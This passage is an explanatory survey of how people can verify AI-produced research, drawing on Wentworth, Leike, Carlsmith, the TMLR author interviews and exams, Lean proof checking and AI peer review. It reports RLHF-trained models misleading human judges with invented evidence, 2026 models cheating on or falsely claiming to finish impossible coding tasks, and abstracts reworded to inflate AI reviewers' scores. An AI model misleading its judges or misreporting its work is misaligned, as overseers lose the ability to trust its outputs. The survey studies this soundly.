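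He also says that people who outsource alignment research are like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to ask for something possible. Trial and error doesn't help, because a client who can't recognise a failure won't ask anyone to fix it.

Critics answer that non-experts work productively with experts every day, and that people too confused to recognise a good solution are unlikely to find one themselves. The second point is less convincing if people learn what a good solution looks like by doing the research.

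Part of the dispute is about who does the checking. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who now works at Anthropic, expects people to understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing because "it’s our domain of expertise after all". He means experts in the field, whereas Wentworth's client is an outside reader. Both could be right about their own cases, but Wentworth doubts that anyone is yet an expert in aligning AI much more intelligent than people. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* summarises Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that people who train AI to do research they don't understand may train it to repeat their own mistakes.

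The standard for a successful check also varies. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. The orthopaedic reviewers in Leopold's experiment found fewer than one in five of the planted errors. A funder choosing among many applicants can accept that if better work still tends to get better reviews, but even one serious mistake may be unacceptable to someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system.

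### Carlsmith's middle position

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks that whether research is easier to check than to produce depends on how people evaluate it. In some research, they only have to see whether a number has improved. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations against new data. He includes mathematics in this group because it has strong methods of checking. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they have to rely on "just thinking about it".

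Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from normal science by how people can check the work, not by how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't class it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research, where experts go on disagreeing for decades.

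Much alignment research is experimental, and some of it produces a single number. One example is the *performance gap recovered*, used in research on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger AI model:

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak supervisor's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak supervisor's answers. If these are 60%, 80% and 72%, the method has recovered 0.6 of the gap between *W* and *C*. Anyone with the data can check this calculation. It is much harder to judge whether the method would still work when people are the weak supervisors of a far more capable system.

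Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about using AI for experimental alignment research. He hopes that doing a lot of it would help people find better ways to evaluate conceptual alignment research, for example by testing whether physicists who don't know string theory can use AI to reach correct results in it. But he acknowledges that this is harder to test in philosophy, where people often disagree about the right answer.

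He also points out that people rarely judge work on its content alone. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. If the suspect were far more intelligent, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. Readers similarly trusted polished papers because polish took effort, and LLMs have weakened that inference.

### Combining the evidence

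Deciding whether an AI system is safe means combining many results, which is partly conceptual work even if each result comes from an experiment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that people could get this step badly wrong even if every individual paper is right and the AI systems aren't sabotaging the research.

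They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is safe, but that all depend on the same assumption about how such systems work. As an illustration, suppose a reader initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the system is unsafe. If the shared assumption means that all ten provide no more evidence than one, the odds are only 2 to 1 and that chance is about 33%. Checking each paper separately, however carefully, wouldn't reveal the difference.

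Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when copies of one AI model do most of the research, because the copies share training and so probably share blind spots. Human researchers share assumptions too. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and they changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physicists could wait for that correction without serious harm, but a company that releases an unsafe AI system may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

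### Four kinds of claim

People who disagree about whether "research" is easy to check often have different parts of it in mind.

| Claim | What a check involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof is correct | Following every step | A field expert with enough time, or a computer if the proof is in a suitable language |
| An experiment gives the reported result | Inspecting the code and data, then running it again | Someone with the technical skills, the equipment and access to the records |
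| A conceptual argument is sound | Looking for hidden assumptions, counterexamples and better explanations | Field experts, who may not agree |
| A question matters | Working out who would do something differently if they had the answer | The people it should help, together with field experts, and sometimes nobody for years |

The claim that research is easier to check than to produce is most convincing for proofs. Language models have produced persuasive but false proofs that could fool a hurried reader, but a computer can check a formal proof however persuasive it sounds. The reader still has to decide whether the theorem is the one they need. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagines an AI that offers a proof that a particular fridge is the best one for its owner. The owner may not understand their own preferences well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones.

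Experiments vary more in how hard they are to check. Repeating one on a computer may take an afternoon, but repeating a clinical trial can cost as much as the original. Readers usually save money by trusting the records instead. The comment about the fridge also mentions a biology paper about inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell whether its result is right.

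Even Leike was cautious about conceptual arguments in 2022. He wrote that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work makes real progress, and that their opinions are a poor measure of it. The reviews of MIRI's work in 2016 had the same weakness, since reviewers could confirm that a theorem was correct and still disagree about whether it was useful.

The claim that a research question matters is probably the hardest to check, and an agenda that has drifted from its purpose gets this claim wrong. Bowkis and colleagues list choosing research directions among the tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. Christiano is optimistic about verification, but he thinks many alignment projects don't address the main difficulties, partly because researchers prefer problems they can make progress on. If he is right, even experts in the field can spend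 years on sound work that doesn't serve its purpose.

Leike answered in 2026 that choosing directions takes up very little of his team's time, so automating everything else would still help a great deal. He also suggested letting AI systems try many ideas and then picking out the interesting results. But a bad choice of direction can waste all the work that follows, even if the choice took little time, and picking out results takes some of the same judgment as choosing a direction. Leike acknowledged in a post on X that year that most alignment research "requires research taste when evaluating".

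### Training AI on human approval

Even if people can usually recognise good work, they may find it harder when an AI system has been trained to win their approval. A commenter on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that rewarding research for looking promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them.

A 2024 experiment found this effect in simpler tasks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answer that people rate highly. Models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs, and people then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

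After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 points for the programs. The trained models sometimes supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Some of their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people wrote.

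The training could change the models' answers as well as how they presented them, so this isn't purely a presentation effect. It is closer to what might happen to a research agenda that people reward for looking good.

The problem could be smaller or larger in judging research than in these tasks. It could be smaller because a reviewer usually has hours instead of minutes, knows the subject and can ask for the code. It could be larger because Wen and colleagues could tell that approval had diverged from accuracy only by knowing the right answers. A funder has no such answers for a research programme and could mistake the same failure for success.

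Models from 2026 still sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. These figures don't measure how often people believed the models. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry more about harder tasks, where people would have to notice a bad judgment instead of a failed program.

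Leike reports that newer models behave much better in automated safety tests, which he calls the best available measure, though a very imperfect one. However, he says his team made little progress on tasks without clear criteria for success, despite spending much of 2025 on the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two experiments to study this question. The first would use tasks that a field expert can judge but an outside reader can't, and would measure how much a given method helps outside readers, using the expert's verdict as the answer key. In the second, one team would use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with its own AI assistance, would try to find them. This would be a harder test because the errors would be chosen to be difficult to spot.

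## What helps people judge work they cannot fully follow?

Telling reviewers to ignore fluent prose or a striking result probably won't help much, but a journal or funder can give them better evidence. An integrity audit lets them compare the authors' description with the records, and carrying out a proposal lets them judge the result instead of predicting it. In 2026 journals and researchers tried or proposed several other remedies, mostly in response to AI-written papers.

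| Remedy | What readers no longer have to rely on | Evidence that it helps | What it helps people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking code, logs and data | The authors' account of what they did | A language model spotted flaws 74% of the time with these records and 51% without | Correctness |
| Carrying out a proposed idea | The promise that it will work | Ratings of AI-generated ideas fell sharply afterwards | Correctness and contribution |
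| Interviewing the authors | Polished text as a sign that they understand the work | One small trial and one test of an automated exam | Correctness, indirectly |
| Asking how a paper fits the authors' agenda | Nothing, since it adds another statement by the authors | None yet | Relevance, in principle |
| Requiring clear writing | Guesses about what an obscure passage means | No test of the rule itself | All three, indirectly |
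| Declining to review machine-written prose | Fluent prose as a sign of the authors' involvement | None yet | None of them directly |
| Checking a proof by computer | How convincing the proof sounds | Very strong | Correctness, in mathematics |
| Reading an AI review | The reader's own ability to find flaws | Better than expert reviews in one study, but the paper's wording affects the scores | Mainly correctness |

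Most of these remedies concern correctness. Only the agenda statement aims mainly at relevance, and nobody has tested it.

### Asking authors about their own papers

Submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a volunteer-run journal, tripled in a year, and single-author submissions rose thirteenfold, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The journal's editors now reject about 53% of papers without sending them to reviewers, up from about 6% in 2023.

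Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, wanted to know whether these quick rejections were sound. Between 14 and 28 August 2026 he informally picked ten papers that were heading for one and invited their authors to talk first. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy and a third missed the appointment. Shah met the other seven, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. He asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant, and harder ones about particular equations, theorems and experimental choices.

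Only one paper's author could answer every question. Three other papers had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. The remaining three papers each had a single author, who couldn't answer even the basic questions. Two of these three seemed to have almost no understanding of their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several important results in its abstract. Two of the three later emailed answers, which the AI-text detector Pangram classified as entirely AI-written.

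An author can understand a paper well and still be wrong. TMLR rejected all ten papers, including the one whose author had answered every question. Shah had found a major error in one of that paper's main conclusions. The author acknowledged the error, and TMLR invited a corrected version.

The sample wasn't random, and it came entirely from papers that an editor expected to reject, so the trial can't show how common the problem is among TMLR's authors. Times Higher Education's *Researchers submitting AI-assisted papers they 'don't understand'* (2026) describes "an emerging trend", but Shah had no interviews from earlier years for comparison. Some researchers who submitted weak papers may have struggled with such questions before LLMs existed.

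It is also unclear how well an outside reader could conduct such an interview. Shah is a machine-learning researcher, yet he used an LLM to help understand the papers and spent 20 to 25 hours on eight of them. Someone with less training could still ask where the paper supports its main claim and look at that passage. They would find it much harder to judge an answer about a theorem. A confident speaker might also sway them, as confident advisers sway people who can't see the advisers' records.

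### An automated exam

In TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the editors announced that the journal will add interviews to its screening in January 2027. If a paper is selected for an interview, its authors will have to complete it before the paper can go to full review. An automated system called greCAPTCHA, which Shah helped develop, will ask the questions.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype on 31 researchers. Each researcher took one exam on a paper of their own and one on an unfamiliar paper. A language model wrote eight questions about each paper, and the researchers had 15 minutes to answer them. The questions might ask for the unstated reason behind a design choice, or for a realistic situation in which the method would fail.

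If one exam of each kind were picked at random, the one on the researcher's own paper would have the higher score about 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.90). Researchers' scores on unfamiliar papers were not statistically significantly higher when the papers came from their own field, so general knowledge of a field doesn't seem to be enough to pass. But with only 31 people, the study could have missed a modest difference.

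The prototype still makes many mistakes, with a lowest error rate of about 20% according to 机器之心. Suppose that rate applied equally to authors who understand their papers and authors who don't, and that 30 out of 100 examined authors don't. The exam would catch 24 of the 30 but also fail 14 of the other 70, so over a third of those who failed would in fact understand their papers. Some participants worried that the exam would partly measure English and typing speed. One participant who was marked wrong protested that they had designed the thing in question. Payan and colleagues advise against treating a failed exam as proof of misconduct.

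The study also compared authors with people who had no stake in the unfamiliar paper, whereas someone who submits an AI-written paper could spend weeks preparing for questions about it. If they come to understand the paper, the exam has done some good, but Payan and colleagues stress that passing shows only that an author could have checked the work. The author may not have checked it, and may even have invented the data. Participants thought probing questions about minor details worked better than questions about motivation or significance, so the exam reveals little about relevance.

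Interviews are much weaker evidence when an AI system did the research. Interviewing a human author is informative because people usually can't explain work they don't understand, but a language model can discuss almost any paper fluently, including one that reports experiments nobody ran. A funder could question the person who runs the system, but that person may not know why it chose a particular method. It would be better to check the system's code and logs.

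### Statements about the agenda

From January, TMLR will also ask every author to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits their background and wider research agenda. It will publish the answers when it reveals the authors' names. The editors argue that AI can now do much of the methodological work, which makes a single paper less valuable. They want researchers to pursue larger goals instead of producing one paper after another.

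The statement TMLR requests is a weak test of relevance, and for a single paper it is mostly another piece of presentation. The sample answers mostly explain why the authors find a topic interesting. One faculty member writes that a paper continues a "long-standing interest in robustness and data poisoning attacks", but a research agenda can be continuous and still drift away from relevant problems. An industry researcher's answer comes closer to showing relevance, because it identifies devices with limited computing power that the work should help. But a reader has only the researcher's word for this, and an LLM could write something equally convincing about almost any paper. TMLR also doesn't plan to enforce the request strictly and will accept the answer that a paper doesn't fit.

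A series of statements could be more useful because they will be public, so someone could compare an author's tenth with the first and ask why the aim had changed. That would work only if the statements were specific enough that they could turn out to be false, such as a promise that a method will let hospitals detect a particular error. "Making AI safer" is too vague because it fits a great many papers.

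TMLR's demand for more ambitious papers may do more to improve relevance. The editors suggest, for example, that authors release tools people can use, or compare a benchmark with how people use the technology. If people outside the team keep using a tool, their use is evidence that good writing alone couldn't have produced. An attractive demonstration that nobody uses could still impress a reviewer, and AI has made such demonstrations easier to build too. To allow for public tools, TMLR will relax its rules on anonymity, so more reviewers will know who wrote a paper. That could strengthen the guru effect, which seems to depend on an author's reputation.

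### Clear writing and machine writing

In August 2026 TMLR began asking reviewers whether a paper communicates its findings clearly to the people it is for. Its *Acceptance Criteria* already included whether the claims had "accurate, convincing and clear evidence" and whether some of TMLR's readers would be interested in the findings.

According to 机器之心, the editors complained that current AI writing tends to be roundabout, full of jargon and hard to read. A clarity rule is also justified more generally, because readers who can't work out what an experiment involved can't judge whether it was sound. Readers outside the field can't even explain it to someone who could judge it.

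One risk is that reviewers will reward style. The economists in Feld and colleagues' experiment rated papers more highly after editing, even without a rule telling them to value clarity. TMLR limits this risk by telling reviewers to count only problems that "materially impede a reader's ability to understand the work". If reviewers apply the rule as written, a paper that is clear enough shouldn't gain from being elegant. But the rule doesn't screen out weak research that is clearly described. It may also exclude fewer AI-written papers as models improve. TMLR predicts that a fully AI-generated paper is unlikely to pass, but limits that prediction to "current AI systems".

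*Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (Hullman and Siddiq, 2026) invites reviewers to decline to review any paper whose prose appears to be mainly AI-generated. Hullman and Siddiq are concerned more with responsibility than with quality. Reviewers normally assume that authors chose each claim deliberately and are prepared to defend it, but they have less reason to assume this when the prose is machine-written. Hullman and Siddiq argue that reviewers, as volunteers, may save their time for papers where the authors' involvement is less doubtful. They accept that prose is an imperfect guide to that involvement and that nobody should reject a paper because of AI text alone. They hope the commitment will push journals to find better ways of holding authors to account before sending papers to reviewers.

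Within two months, three journals asked Kevin Munger, a political scientist and journal editor, to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-written. None of the journals would act on the authors' missing or incomplete disclosures. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) argues that editors should reject such papers for poor prose, without having to establish who or what wrote them. Munger roughly estimates that taking a paper through review requires 20 times as long as rejecting it at the start.

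Munger's rule has an advantage in not needing a detector. Detectors can be sensitive to their settings. 机器之心 reports that in an analysis by NeurIPS, a change of setting cut the share of papers with AI scores of 90% to 100% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

TMLR and Munger judge the writing itself, while Hullman and Siddiq use it as evidence about the author. The second use seems more likely to be unfair. Reviewers could decline a paper by a careful researcher who had an LLM write up the work in English, yet would still review one by a careless researcher who disguised the LLM's style. Declining a review also doesn't help anyone judge the paper, because the editor has to ask someone else, who may know less about the topic.

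### Proofs that a computer can check

Computer checking almost eliminates the influence of presentation on judgments of whether a mathematical proof is correct. People can write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language such as Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. The computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted.

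A successful check establishes that the theorem written in Lean is true, barring a bug in Lean itself. It doesn't establish that this is the theorem the paper describes in words. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might ask Lean to consider all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version of the theorem is false. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it could pass. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for a reader. If someone accidentally writes a theorem that is much weaker than intended, it may have an easy proof, and Lean will accept that too.

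OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of proof checking. The manuscripts, produced by an internal AI model, reported solutions or progress on 372 unsolved problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day. A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two depended on a related construction, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

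About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. A proof checker will catch a sign error that a person can easily miss in a fluent proof.

However, Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, reports a proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and the corollary is itself an impressive result. But an outside reader who learns that a paper "comes with Lean code" may assume that a computer has checked its headline claim. The code could then work rather like Eriksson's equation, making a claim more credible without supporting it, even though the mathematics in the code is sound.

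For most theorems, a mathematician who knows Lean can easily compare the two statements, but some take far more work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem whose human proof runs to thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post argues that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

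Outside readers may also be unable to run the check themselves. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the writer's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers will therefore have to trust someone else's report of the check, but that means trusting only the person's honesty and competence with the software, not their opinion of the mathematics.

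A computer cannot determine whether a theorem was worth proving. The day after OpenAI's release, a group of mathematicians opposed to AI's role in their subject complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work, 金融界 reports. This objection about relevance is only partly persuasive, because the model was working on unsolved problems, at least one of which had occupied mathematicians for decades. When other people posed a question before the research began, an outside reader has some evidence of the research's contribution that doesn't come from the paper's introduction. This is weaker evidence that anyone outside mathematics needs the answer.

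Relevance matters for proof checking too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathise with the aim of translating all of mathematics into languages such as Lean, but warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage.

### AI reviews

Outside readers who can't find a paper's flaws themselves can now ask an AI system to look for them. King and Worthington found that its review may be better than an expert's. They took 124 drafts that university researchers had submitted to a Harvard service, along with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews with no indication of which were human, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources,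 and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers' rate.

An AI judge might simply prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also tested the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The human reviews were a demanding comparison, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. But the experts' task was to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether it deserved publication or funding. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the AI's advice improved the papers. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. In one that they cite, human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

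Presentation can also sway AI reviewers. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to reword the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, leaving the rest of each paper unchanged. For about 38% of the papers, at least one of three kinds of rewording raised the AI reviewer's score by a statistically significant amount. In those cases, the average gain was 1.31 points out of 10 with one reviewing model and 0.88 with another. The average across all 80 papers would have been smaller. One kind of rewording exaggerated the papers' claims, so the gains weren't always due to presentation alone. The strongest kind worked less often on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, raising scores for 20% of them with one model and 5% with the other.

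Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the methods and results were the same. A reader therefore can't avoid presentation effects by looking only at an AI reviewer's soundness score.

Li and colleagues assumed, but didn't test, that expert human reviewers would see little difference in merit between the versions. There is some evidence that AI reviewers are more sensitive to wording than people are. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) covers over 99,000 journal articles. In many fields, an abstract's complexity was more closely associated with ChatGPT's scores than with estimates of experts' scores. But this is a correlation, and complex abstracts may describe different kinds of research.

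The two main findings are compatible, because King and Worthington studied the quality of an AI's comments, while Li and colleagues studied AI scores and used smaller models. A human decision-maker should probably take the comments seriously and largely ignore the score. If an AI comments that a table contradicts the conclusion, a funder can look at the table or ask the authors, and the wording of the abstract won't affect the answer. If the AI reports no problems, the funder has much less to check.

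TMLR uses AI reviews in roughly this way. Since July 2026, it has been adding an AI review to the human reviews of every submission. The AI review covers only soundness and makes no recommendation about acceptance. Human reviewers may consult LLMs but must read the paper and form their own opinion.

Asking several AI systems for a score may help less than it seems to. Li and colleagues found that abstracts reworded to raise one model's scores often scored higher with another company's model too. The systems seem to share some of the bias *B* in the earlier model of reviewers' ratings, and averaging their scores doesn't remove the shared part.
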